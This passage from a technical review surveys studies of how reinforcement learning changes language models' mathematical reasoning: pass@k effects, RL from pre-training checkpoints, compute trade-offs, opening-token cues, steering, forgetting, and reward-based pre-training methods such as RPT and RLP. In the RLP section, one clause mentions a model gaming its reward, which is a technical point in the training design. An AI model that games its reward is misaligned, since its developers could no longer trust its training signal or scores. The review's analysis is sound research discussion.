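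In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million parameters on mathematical text and several sets of questions with worked solutions, each set in its own recognizable format. They then applied RL directly, using school maths questions. The models settled on a single format within the first pass through those questions, and accuracy rose most during the same period.

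One base model wrote 62% of its solutions in the format of a dataset called OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in the format of TinyGSM, a set of short programs. After RL, almost all of its solutions were in the TinyGSM format. Zhao and colleagues then trained a new base model with twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in the corpus. Before RL, the new model produced a similar mix of formats, and its TinyGSM solutions were more accurate than its OpenMathInstruct1 solutions. But this time RL shifted the model to the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and it ended up less accurate than the first model. A researcher without access to the corpora would have struggled to explain why the same RL had opposite effects on the two base models.

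### RL from successive checkpoints

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (June 2026), Bansal and colleagues asked how early in pre-training RL begins to work. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints (copies of the weights) along the way. The corpus was about a fifth maths and included FLAN, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions with answers, so the base model had already seen some demonstrations.

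From successive checkpoints they ran three kinds of training:

- direct RL, using GRPO with 32 rollouts per question
- SFT on one worked solution per question
- SFT, followed by RL on the same questions

They continued each run until the scores stopped improving, then tested the models on GSM8K and MATH.

After 4 billion tokens of pre-training, direct RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. The widely used Chinchilla scaling rule recommends roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 billion for this model, so RL worked after a fifth of the recommended amount. From 10 billion tokens onwards, direct RL beat SFT alone at pass@1 and matched SFT followed by RL. With 8 or 32 attempts per problem, all three methods were about equal.

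From checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL failed with some random seeds, and Bansal and colleagues report results from the runs that worked. In one failed run, the training reward rose almost exactly as it did in a successful one, but the reward on held-out questions never exceeded 10%, the amount given for correct formatting alone, and pass@32 fell. RL can therefore reach 18% from that checkpoint, but a single run might achieve almost nothing.

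The checkpoints also came from the middle of one long run, before the learning rate had finished falling. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) warn in *EvoLM* that such checkpoints can perform worse than models whose learning rate has fully decayed. Finishing pre-training normally might therefore have produced some of the improvement seen under RL. Qi's team avoided this problem by training over 100 models, each with a complete learning rate schedule.

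### Harder problems need better preparation

On MATH, direct RL still improved the base model, but it stayed behind SFT followed by RL throughout pre-training. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens. It scored higher both before and after RL, but RL added no more than it had for the smaller model. Second, they kept the model at 1 billion parameters and mixed in another 10 billion tokens, mostly maths, which made the gain from RL much larger. Direct RL now matched SFT alone and came closer to SFT followed by RL.

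The extra text also took far less compute than the larger model. Pre-training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the text added about 20%, while the larger model quadrupled the total. The comparison slightly disadvantages the larger model, which had only 12.5 tokens per parameter. A 4-billion-parameter model is also too small to settle whether massive size is essential for direct RL, as Tang and colleagues had concluded from their two Ring models. But the result shows that a fourfold increase in size need not make RL more effective.

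The added text included over a billion tokens of worked solutions to MATH-style problems. So on the harder test, direct RL caught up with SFT only after the researchers put more demonstrations into pre-training.

Sampling more rollouts did not help in the same way. Bansal and colleagues trained the finished OLMo 2 1B model with either 5 or 64 rollouts per question, including on questions it rarely solved. Final accuracy was about the same, but training with 5 rollouts reached it with less computation. This may be because drawing fewer rollouts per question lets a developer try more questions with the same number of samples.

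Qi and colleagues also found that RL depends on earlier training in the same subject. They pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of educational web pages, then on varying amounts of mathematical text, and then applied SFT and RL. Without the mathematical text, RL sometimes made the model worse than it was after SFT. The more mathematical text they added, the more RL tended to help. More SFT reduced the gain from RL.

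### Expansion and sharpening in one experiment

The most important result from Bansal and colleagues is that direct RL raised pass@32 on GSM8K as well as pass@1. In the conventional order, SFT raised both measures, and RL then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32, as in the earlier sharpening studies. Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening is largely an artifact of the SFT stage. They suggest that RL after SFT mostly refines what the model already knows and discovers little, because SFT has already shown the model solutions to the same questions.

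Another explanation fits the results equally well. RL may raise a low starting pass@32 and lower a high one, whichever kind of training produced it. From 10 billion tokens onwards, both routes ended at about the same pass@32, but SFT had made the gain before RL started, while in direct RL the whole gain came during RL.

The base model also had little chance to overtake the RL model in only 32 attempts. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, base models often needed more attempts than that, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

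The researchers also gave the base model eight worked examples in each prompt and gave the trained models none. This was reasonable because a bare question would have understated what the base model could do, and eight examples gave it its best scores. But the trained models had learned the expected format during training, and examples in a prompt may not fully make up for that. Some of the gain at every number of attempts could therefore come from better formatting. Another limitation is that nearly all the evidence for expansion comes from school arithmetic.

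### Many demonstrations per problem

The comparison with SFT used one solution per question, although the dataset had about 23. When Bansal and colleagues used all of them, part of the result reversed, and SFT alone beat both direct RL and SFT followed by RL at 8 and 32 attempts. Adding RL after SFT on all the solutions gave the best pass@1. They consider one solution per question more realistic because good solutions are expensive. That is reasonable if people write the solutions, but less so if a developer has a stronger model that can produce them cheaply.

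*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on existing Qwen base models. With one correct solution per maths question, SFT did worse than RL on a set of general reasoning tests. With as many responses as RL had sampled, about 138,000, including about 98,000 with wrong answers, SFT generalized about as well as RL. It did better than RL when 90% of the responses came from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B. However, a developer has to run RL first to get most of that data, so this kind of SFT cannot replace RL.

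In the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, SFT also lowered average scores on six general benchmarks outside maths by 4 to 8 points, whether it used one solution per question or many. Direct RL left those scores almost unchanged. One possible reason is that RL moves the model less far from its starting distribution. But the listed settings also give SFT a learning rate 40 times as high as RL's, and only RL had a KL penalty. The experiment therefore compares two typical recipes and doesn't show how much of the drop comes from imitation itself.

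Scores on benchmarks like these can also depend partly on how a model formats its answers. In the tests by Hou and colleagues, one SFT model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Random guessing would score far higher, so the model was probably formatting its answers in a way the scoring program could not read.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a simple form of mixed training. At each step, they computed two updates from the same weights, one on a batch of RL rollouts and one on a batch of demonstrations, and applied the average. Each objective had its own optimizer, which scales updates by the recent size of the gradients, so large gradients from one objective did not distort the other's scaling. Among methods that used one demonstration per question, this one had the best pass@32 at every checkpoint and kept the general scores intact. The abstract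 describes the method as better across metrics, but the results section reports a lower pass@1 than direct RL or SFT alone, which makes it the worse choice for a user who reads only one answer.

### Dividing compute between pre-training and RL

A developer with a fixed budget also has to decide when to stop pre-training and start RL. Shen and colleagues (July 2026) studied this with chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move. They trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to about 52 billion tokens of human games, at four tokens per move.

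These models had been trained only on moves, so Shen's team used SFT to teach them a way of writing out their reasoning. To make the demonstrations, the team sampled several continuations of a position from a pre-trained model, merged those that began with the same moves into a tree, and wrote out the branches one after another, followed by the best line. In the RL stage, the model received a puzzle and got a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution, and 0 otherwise.

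The researchers ran RL on models of four sizes, starting from 36 combinations of size and amount of pre-training. Every model went through SFT before RL, so the RL results all describe changes to an SFT model and can't show how RL applied directly to the base models would have done.

The results followed a simple formula:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\left(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

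Here $R$ is pass@1 after RL, $L$ is the pre-training loss, $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pre-training tokens, $C$ is the compute spent on RL, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount. The function $f$ gives the score at the reference amount, and $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. For example, if $f$ is 40% and $g$ is 5 points, a model trained with a tenth of the reference RL compute would score 35%.

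Pre-training loss predicted the score after RL well, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL compute examined and 0.99 at the largest. It predicted the score right after SFT less well. The gain per tenfold increase depended more on the number of pre-training tokens than on the number of parameters. Bansal and colleagues also found that data mattered more than model size.

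The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because pass@1 can't exceed 100%. Shen and colleagues present it as an approximation to the early part of an S-shaped curve. It already fitted poorly on easy puzzles, where the stronger models were close to their maximum.

With a small total budget, nearly all the compute should go to pre-training. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL grew from 5% to 32% as the budget increased. Extra pre-training helps less and less, and a better starting model makes RL more productive. When Shen and colleagues extrapolated the formula across model sizes, they got a best RL share of about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model and 28% for the 680-million-parameter one.

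These shares are for pass@1. With 16 attempts, RL improved the smallest of the four models, but the larger models' scores stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell, so more pre-training was often a better use of compute. A developer who plans to sample many answers and check them should therefore start RL later than one who needs a single good answer.

RL's effect on individual moves helps explain this. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves the SFT model already favored. On hard puzzles, it reinforced wrong moves the model already favored as well as rare correct ones. Reinforcing a wrong move lowers both pass@1 and pass@16. Making a rare correct move common improves pass@1 much more than pass@16, because even a move with a probability of 4% appears at least once in 16 attempts about 48% of the time.

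To test this outside chess, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mostly mathematical text and ran SFT and RL from checkpoints taken between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Checkpoints with lower loss again scored higher after RL. In both cases, the pre-training text was close to the task. Loss on a general web corpus may be a poorer guide to performance after RL, since it also reflects how well the model predicts recipes and news.

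### Problems just out of reach

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) had the tightest control over the data. A program generated word problems from graphs of quantities, such as the number of elephants in one valley and the total number of animals in a zoo. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty, and the same calculation could appear in a story about animals or schools. A response counted as correct only if every step was right, which excluded the lucky guesses that can inflate pass@k.

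The researchers pre-trained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO directly to this base model. They skipped SFT because the pre-training data already consisted of questions with solutions, so pre-training served the same purpose.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, because the base model's pass@128 was already close to the maximum. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%. The benefit disappeared when the RL problems were familiar or far too hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose problems at the "edge of competence", which the model fails on one attempt but can solve given many.

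They also tested how much of a new setting a model must see in pre-training before RL can carry a skill over to it. Pre-training covered problems with up to 20 operations in one type of story, but only the simplest, two-operation problems in another. RL then used both types equally. When the second type made up none or 0.1% of the pre-training data, RL failed to carry the skill over. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems of the second type.

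Zhang and colleagues then divided a fixed amount of compute between RL and mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Spending 20% on RL gave the best one-attempt accuracy on problems of that length. Spending 80% on RL worked better for the longer problems. Mid-training plus RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on these longer problems.

Rewarding only the answer also reinforces any wrong steps on the way to it, so a last experiment added credit for correct steps. This raised pass@1 on the longer problems by 4% to 5%. Checking steps is easy when a program can compare them with the correct graph, but much harder for ordinary maths questions, where several solutions may be valid.

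### Where the designs disagree

The studies' results seem to differ on whether RL expands what a model can solve. The table shows how pass@k changed at the largest number of attempts for which each study reports a clear trend.

| Study | Training before RL | Attempts | Effect of RL on pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | general and maths corpus | 32 | rose |
| Bansal and colleagues | the same, then SFT on the RL questions | 32 | fell slightly |
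| Zhao and colleagues | corpus with many worked school maths solutions | 64 | fell slightly |
| Zhang and colleagues, familiar problems | solved problems of the same length | 128 | unchanged |
| Zhang and colleagues, longer problems | solved problems that were shorter | 128 | rose |
| Qi and colleagues | general and maths corpus, then SFT on other questions | 16 | rose, then fell with more RL |
| Shen and colleagues | chess games, then SFT | 16 | rose for the smallest model, nearly flat for larger ones |

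Direct RL can cause sharpening and RL after SFT can cause expansion, so SFT alone does not explain sharpening. Zhao and colleagues trained a model without an SFT stage, and its pass@64 still fell towards the end of RL. A KL penalty ten times as strong kept pass@64 stable, with about the same pass@1. In one comparison by Qi and colleagues, RL after SFT raised single-attempt accuracy from 12.8% to 17.5% and pass@16 from 34.5% to 45.1%. Pass@16 fell only when they went through the RL questions more than four times.

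A better explanation for the pattern is how much the earlier training left for RL to learn. Zhao's corpus contained millions of worked solutions derived from the same school maths set that supplied the RL questions, so the model had already had something like SFT during pre-training. Qi's team used different questions for SFT and RL, which left RL more to learn. This fits Qu's argument that RL's effect depends on what the model can already do. It also keeps part of Bansal's explanation, since SFT on the questions used for RL is one way to leave RL less to learn.

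None of these studies separated the two explanations. Researchers could do so by running identical RL on two models with the same pass@32, one that reached it through SFT and the other through longer pre-training. If only the SFT model then lost pass@32, SFT would be the cause.

Shen and colleagues found that SFT with written-out alternatives gave larger models a higher pass@16 than SFT on the winning moves alone. Together with the results from 23 solutions per question, this suggests that narrow demonstrations hinder exploration more than SFT itself does.

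The studies also differ on how early RL should begin. Bansal and colleagues found it effective after 4 billion tokens of pre-training, while Shen and colleagues found that starting from weakly pre-trained models was a poor use of compute. Both can be right, because Bansal's team measured the improvement from RL without comparing it with other uses of the same compute. Their set of GSM8K-like questions has about 80,000 examples. Ten passes over the set, with 32 rollouts per question, would produce about 25.6 million rollouts. At 200 tokens per rollout, the model would generate about 5 billion tokens during RL, more than the 4 billion it had been trained on before RL began.

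## Inspection of models before and after reinforcement

Researchers who have a model's weights from before and after RL can give both versions the same text and compare their next-token probabilities, or compare the weights themselves. These comparisons can show which parts of an answer or of the network changed, whereas pass@k only measures the effect on scores.

### Most next-token choices stay the same

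In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a team at Alibaba compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by direct RL. One came from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, and the other used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty and more room for tokens to gain probability. The team measured how much each RL model's next-token distribution differed from the base model's at every position in the RL model's answers to AIME questions. The difference was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for the *SimpleRL-Zoo* model and more than 83% for the DAPO model. On average, it was largest near the start of an answer, but large differences also appeared at scattered later positions. SFT of the same base model changed many more positions.

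The few changed positions strongly affect accuracy. When the base model generated the answers but a small fraction of the tokens came from the RL model, accuracy gradually rose towards the RL model's level. Using a similarly small number of base-model tokens in the RL model's answers lowered accuracy to the base model's level. RL had mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model.

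Even 2% of positions amounts to 100 in a 5,000-token answer, and each different token changes the text that the model continues from.

### Two opening tokens

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested how well a base model does if someone else chooses its first two tokens. To find a good opening without an answer key, they listed the 20 openings the model was most likely to write on 100 maths problems. They used each opening to sample 16 answers to each of 30 problems, then kept the opening whose final answers agreed most. Agreement is a useful substitute for accuracy because correct answers match, while mistakes often differ. For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening scored within 1.1 points of the best of the 500 they tried.

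That opening, a period and a blank line followed by "Okay", raised Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the released version trained with direct RL. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised the score from 72% to 87%, about the same as RL.

In one test question, 834 students take music, which is two thirds of the school, and the model has to find the total number of students. When Olmo began with "Answer", it wrote 1002 and stopped. When it began with "Okay", it worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, 1251.

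Wang and colleagues also ran 300 RL updates on each model. When they compared each model before and after RL on identical text, the difference was largest at the first two positions and stayed small afterwards. RL raised the probability of opening with "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo, and with "Alright," from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen.

They then had one Olmo model write the opening and the other continue, switching two tokens after the first blank line. These are the scores on MATH-500:

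| | Base model continues | RL model continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model opens** | 41.7% | 43.7% |
| **RL model opens** | 77.7% | 75.1% |

When the RL model wrote the opening, the base model needed no further help. The RL model's poor result after an opening by the base model is harder to interpret, because some of the base model's answers are as short as "Answer: 1002", with no blank line, and may have left the RL model nothing to write.

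Part of the gain comes from a low starting score. Without a fixed opening, 56% of Olmo's responses began with a single line break, often followed by "Answer" or "Problem", and only a quarter of these were correct. This resembles the badly fitting templates that Liu and colleagues found. With 16 attempts per problem, Olmo solved 94% of MATH-500 without the cue and 95% with it, so the cue mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Some other openings led to much longer responses that scored worse than no cue, so extra length does not explain the gain.

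### From "Okay" to "Chicken"

"Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data. These are long worked solutions that other models wrote. To test whether such data can give a word its effect, Wang and colleagues went back to the end of pre-training and ran 10 billion tokens of mid-training on three versions of the text. In the second version, they replaced every "okay" with "chicken". In the third, they also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a set of short question-and-answer documents. The table gives MATH-500 scores for the three resulting models:

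| Mid-training text | No fixed opening | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8% | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| "okay" changed to "chicken" | 23.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| The same, with "Question:" changed to "Okay," | 26.7% | 0.2% | 40.1% |

After the original training, "Chicken" led the model to invent a problem about chicken nuggets instead of factoring an expression. After the first edit, it wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. The third model responded to "Okay" by writing a new question. When the researchers repeated the first edit on the full 100 billion tokens, the model reached 76.9% with "Chicken", compared with 18.2% for the unedited model at the same stage. Similar edits also worked on another model, SmolLM3-3B.

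Olmo's base model had learned to write out checks of its work before RL, by predicting the next token in supervised data that contained other models' solutions. RL made it more likely to begin a response with "Okay", and 97% of responses that began this way contained phrases about checking the work, compared with 5% of those that began with "To". DeepSeek had presented checking and reconsidering as behavior that emerged during RL.

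The experiment shows that training data can create a cue, but it does not fully explain where "Okay" got its effect. "Okay" already improved accuracy before mid-training, and it still worked after the researchers removed it from the mid-training text. "Hmm" worked almost as well, at 30.4%, although it opens only 13 of the 148,607 traces. Ordinary pre-training text must therefore have contributed to the effect of these words.

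Removing "okay" from mid-training mainly cut the model's probability of writing it after the blank line, from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million. RL from that model would almost never sample "Okay", so it would presumably reinforce "Chicken" instead, and the mid-training data would have determined which word RL could reinforce.

The main results come from two model families, Olmo 3 and Qwen3. No opening worked for Llama-3.1-8B, and the best openings added only two or three points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The researchers' own RL runs were also short compared with R1-Zero's 10,400 updates. On AIME 2024, a harder test, Qwen3-14B scored higher with its opening (30.0%) than after RL (26.6%). Olmo's opening raised its score from 12.0% to 23.3%, but the released RL model scored 35.2%.

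### What the opening leaves out

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to explain the rest of RL's gain on 120 AIME problems. They applied direct RL to Qwen3-4B-Base, then tried to reproduce its gain by changing how the base model generated its answers. One method generated answers with the base model but used the RL model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions.

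| How the answer was written | Accuracy with one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's most likely token wherever the models differed | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the RL model's token wherever they differed | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |

The opening word recovered about a third of RL's gain, and the later replacements recovered more than half. Making the base model less random at the same positions helped much less (third row), so most of this later benefit came from the RL model's particular choices. The RL model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but inserting such words by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit.

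Zhang and colleagues also tried Karan and Du's power sampling, which favors whole answers that the base model finds likely. It helped on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. Strengthening the base model's own preferences is therefore not enough on hard problems.

With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model solved 61.4%. This suggests that RL reduced the variety of answers more than was necessary for its gain in accuracy. Using the mixture takes more compute than using the RL model alone, because it needs the trained RL model and runs both models at every token.

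### Steering a base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) changed the base model's activations instead of its tokens. They first used a reasoning model's activations to sort its sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they trained a *steering vector*, which is added to the base model's activations to make it behave that way.

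Both models then processed the same text as the answer grew. When they predicted the same next token, the base model generated it. When their predictions differed, the researchers' program used the reasoning model's activations to select a category and added the matching vector to the base model, which then generated the token.

Steering 5% to 12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the gain on average for the four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which had gone through direct RL. For four models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, steering recovered only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while SFT on a stronger model's answers teaches it new ones.

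The averages are hard to compare because the two groups mostly had different base models and reached different scores. At 1.5 billion parameters, for instance, SFT raised one base model's MATH-500 score from 66.5% to 93.4%, while RL raised another's from 39.1% to 58.6%. The comparison is fairer at 32 billion parameters, where all three reasoning models came from the same base and had similar scores:

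| Training after Qwen2.5-32B | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct RL (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| SFT on R1's solutions | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| SFT, then RL (QwQ-32B) | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

The difference is still large, so the conclusion has some support. Control experiments on two of the RL models also showed that the categories matter. Choosing a category at random reduced the recovered share from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and random directions made the base model perform worse than without steering. However, the researchers had trained the vectors to predict the reasoning model's tokens. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery for the fine-tuned models could also mean that a few vectors reproduce SFT's changes poorly.

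### Why RL forgets less

Training on a new task often makes a model worse at others, which researchers call *forgetting*. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At the same score on the new task, models trained with SFT had forgotten more than models trained with RL. They tried dozens of settings for each method, so their result does not depend on one badly chosen learning rate, as Bansal and colleagues' might.

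The forward KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, averaged over the new task's prompts, predicted forgetting without any data from earlier tasks. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image task. The size of the weight changes was a much worse predictor.

The example in which a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and B and C are correct, shows why RL tends to move a model less than SFT does. The filtered mix of 75% B and 25% C is the closest always-correct policy to the starting model, with a reverse KL divergence of 0.92. The divergence is 1.20 for a model that always answers B and 2.30 for one that copies a demonstrator who always writes C. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealized policy gradient reaches the closest correct policy. Real training drifts towards B, but still ends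 closer to the starting model than SFT on C does.

If the demonstrator had written B and C in the right proportions, SFT would have done just as well. The researchers tested this in the image task, where a network had to give any even digit for an even number and any odd digit for an odd one. They calculated the correct labels closest to the network's original answers and used them for SFT. The network then forgot even less than it did with RL.

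Another experiment separated two possible causes of RL's advantage, on-policy data and learning from wrong answers. GRPO gave similar results to a version of REINFORCE that used only correct answers, so the wrong answers were not essential. SimPO, which trained on both correct and wrong answers from other sources, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. On-policy data was therefore the main cause, at least on the science task tested.

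RL can still cause forgetting. R1-Zero, for example, got worse at following exact instructions. Its training run was far longer than these experiments, which also started from a small model that was already instruction-tuned.

### How many weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training. RL had left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, including 86% in R1-Zero, while SFT had left only 6% to 15% unchanged. They then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models matched or beat the originals, and nearly all their weights ended up the same.

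Much of this apparent sparsity comes from rounding. The models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.01, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of 0.00002 can be lost in rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that training programs usually keep a more precise 32-bit copy, in which small changes add up over many updates. According to *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), nearly every weight can change in the 32-bit copy while about 99% look unchanged in bfloat16. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained entirely in 32-bit precision, the sparsity vanished and performance was identical.

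RL still usually changes fewer weights than SFT, even if its changes aren't confined to a fixed part of the network. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounted the unchanged weights with a method designed for bfloat16 and found 36% to 92% after RL, but typically only 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. However, Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged. As with forgetting, the source of the data seems to matter more than whether the method is SFT or RL.

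It is less clear whether different RL runs find the same solution. In two of Mukherjee's runs with different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. But in *Sparsity Curse* (2026), the updates of two RL models pointed in nearly unrelated directions at each layer. These findings are compatible, since two runs can change many of the same weights in different ways.

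### Small changes and new abilities

A small change to the weights can produce a large gain without adding a new ability. Wang and colleagues edited a single weight matrix in the last layer so that Olmo would start with its reasoning cue 95% of the time. The edit added no mathematical knowledge, but it recovered much of the gain from supplying the cue.

But a small change to a model's weights could still give it a new ability, just as changing one line of a program can give it a new function. The change in R1-Zero is also small only as a share of the model, since the 14% of weights that changed amount to about 94 billion, more than most open models contain.

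The steering and token-replacement experiments show that a base model can carry out many steps if something else determines when to take them. Choosing when to take them can be the hard part, as it was for the model in Qu's experiments that had learned two operations but not how to combine them.

Suppose a solution depends on ten choices, and the base model makes each one correctly 30% of the time. It gets all ten right about six times in a million, so even 1,024 attempts have only a 0.6% chance of producing the solution. If RL raises each probability to 90%, the model succeeds on 35% of attempts. A token-by-token comparison would show only ten changed choices, all among tokens the base model already used, but a user would see the model solve a problem that it almost never solved before.

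## Experiments that merge the training stages

If every stage applies the same kind of update, a developer can reorder the stages or run two of them at once. Some researchers have moved rewards into pre-training, and others have combined demonstrations and rewards in a single phase. Song and colleagues have run the most ambitious trials so far, overlapping each stage's data with the next stage's from late pre-training to the end of RL.

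### Rewards for guessing the next token

Most pre-training text doesn't come with questions and answers, so Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) use the next token as the correct answer. In their method, Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), the model reads part of a text, writes out some reasoning and then guesses what comes next. The guess gets a reward of 1 if it exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. Eight attempts at the same passage form a GRPO group.

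The text came from 4,428 competition maths problems with their solutions. Most tokens are easy to predict without reasoning, so the researchers trained only at positions where a small model's predictions were uncertain.

RPT started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B rather than a base model. DeepSeek had fine-tuned this model on R1's solutions, and it could already reason at length. Even so, at first it predicted only 1.4% of the hardest tokens correctly after reasoning, compared with 20.4% when it predicted the next token directly. RPT raised accuracy after reasoning to 23.8%. Most of that rise came from the model learning an unfamiliar exercise. The gain over direct prediction was about three points, and it required a whole chain of thought for each predicted token.

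The more useful result is that RPT raised accuracy on 200 maths test questions from 51.2% to 56.3%. After further RL on 256 questions, the RPT model reached 58.3% and the original model 52.7%. Dong and colleagues also continued ordinary next-token training on the same text, and accuracy fell to 10.7%. This is a poor baseline because ordinary worked solutions contain little of the long reasoning R1-Distill relies on, and training on them probably stopped the model from reasoning that way. RPT also used far more computation, with 2,048 rollouts in each of 1,000 updates. Ordinary RL on the final answers to the same problems would be a better control.

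### Rewards for useful thoughts

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replace the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one. The model writes a thought $c$ and then gives a probability to the token $x$ that really came next. A slowly updated copy of the model predicts the same token without a thought. The reward is

$$r(c) = \log p(x \mid \text{text}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x \mid \text{text}),$$

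where $\bar{p}$ is the copy's probability. If the copy gives the token 0.2 and the thought raises this to 0.4, the reward is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A thought that lowers it to 0.1 gets $-0.69$. Averaged over text, the reward is the amount by which thinking reduces the ordinary pre-training loss, so no answer key or judge is necessary.

The update compares several thoughts about the same token. Suppose four thoughts lead the model to give the token probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the copy gives it 0.2 without thinking. The rewards are 0.69, 0, 0 and $-0.69$. The method subtracts the mean and multiplies by 4/3 (a correction for the small group), which gives advantages of 0.92, 0, 0 and $-0.92$. If the copy had given the token 0.8 instead, all four rewards would be negative, but the advantages would be the same, because the copy's term is equal for every thought in the group and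 cancels. The model therefore learns to prefer the better thoughts in a group even if thinking makes its predictions worse. The copy cannot affect the update in the algorithm that Hatamizadeh and colleagues print, although they credit the slowly moving copy with discouraging the model from gaming the reward.

Unlike RPT, RLP started from base models. These are the average scores on a set of maths and science tests:

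| Model | Without RLP | With RLP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, continued pre-training on the same text | 30.9% | 36.0% |
| The same, after SFT and RL | 39.9% | 42.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 42.8% | 61.3% |
| The same, after SFT and RL | 65.3% | 68.1% |

The gains from RLP last through later training but shrink, from 5.2 points to 2.6 in the small model and from 18.5 to 2.8 in the large one, although the paper describes them as compounding. Much of the early gain in the 12B model probably came from learning how to answer test questions. Before RLP it scored 24% on MMLU-Pro, which is very low for a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, and SFT and RL alone raised its score to 62%. On the science tests, the model without RLP scored higher, 66.9% to 64.8%, when the researchers averaged the scores of four sampled answers instead of using the model's most likely answer.

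In the small model, RLP beat continued pre-training by only one point in maths. Nearly all of its lead came from science, where continued pre-training had made the model worse.

Comparing methods on the same amount of text also favors RLP, because writing thoughts takes extra computation. The strongest evidence therefore comes from a separate test with equal computation, in which RLP trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 170 million tokens and ordinary pre-training used 6 billion, about 35 times as many. RLP raised the model's score from 34.2% to 43.4%, while ordinary pre-training raised it to 38.0%. In another equal-computation test on the same base model, RLP scored 42.9% and RPT scored 35.7%. Both tests used one small model, so they are weak evidence about large ones.

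The average score depended heavily on the limit on thought length. It was 11.5% with a limit of 64 tokens, far below the starting model's score, and 42.2% with 2,048 tokens. This suggests that RLP changes how the model responds in general, and that a model trained with short thoughts also produces short thoughts on questions that need long ones.

### Whole sentences and a judge

The choice of a single token can depend on wording rather than meaning. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model to reason and then write the next sentence, or fill in a missing sentence between two passages. A second language model judges whether the prediction means the same as the start of the real continuation, and the reward is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. At first the judge required a match with exactly one sentence. This worked badly because some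 sentences hold a single formula and others a complete step of a solution, and the model often wrote more than one sentence's worth.

The base models could not follow the instructions for this exercise, so Li and colleagues ran SFT first. For Qwen3-4B, the later stages had these results on the AIME:

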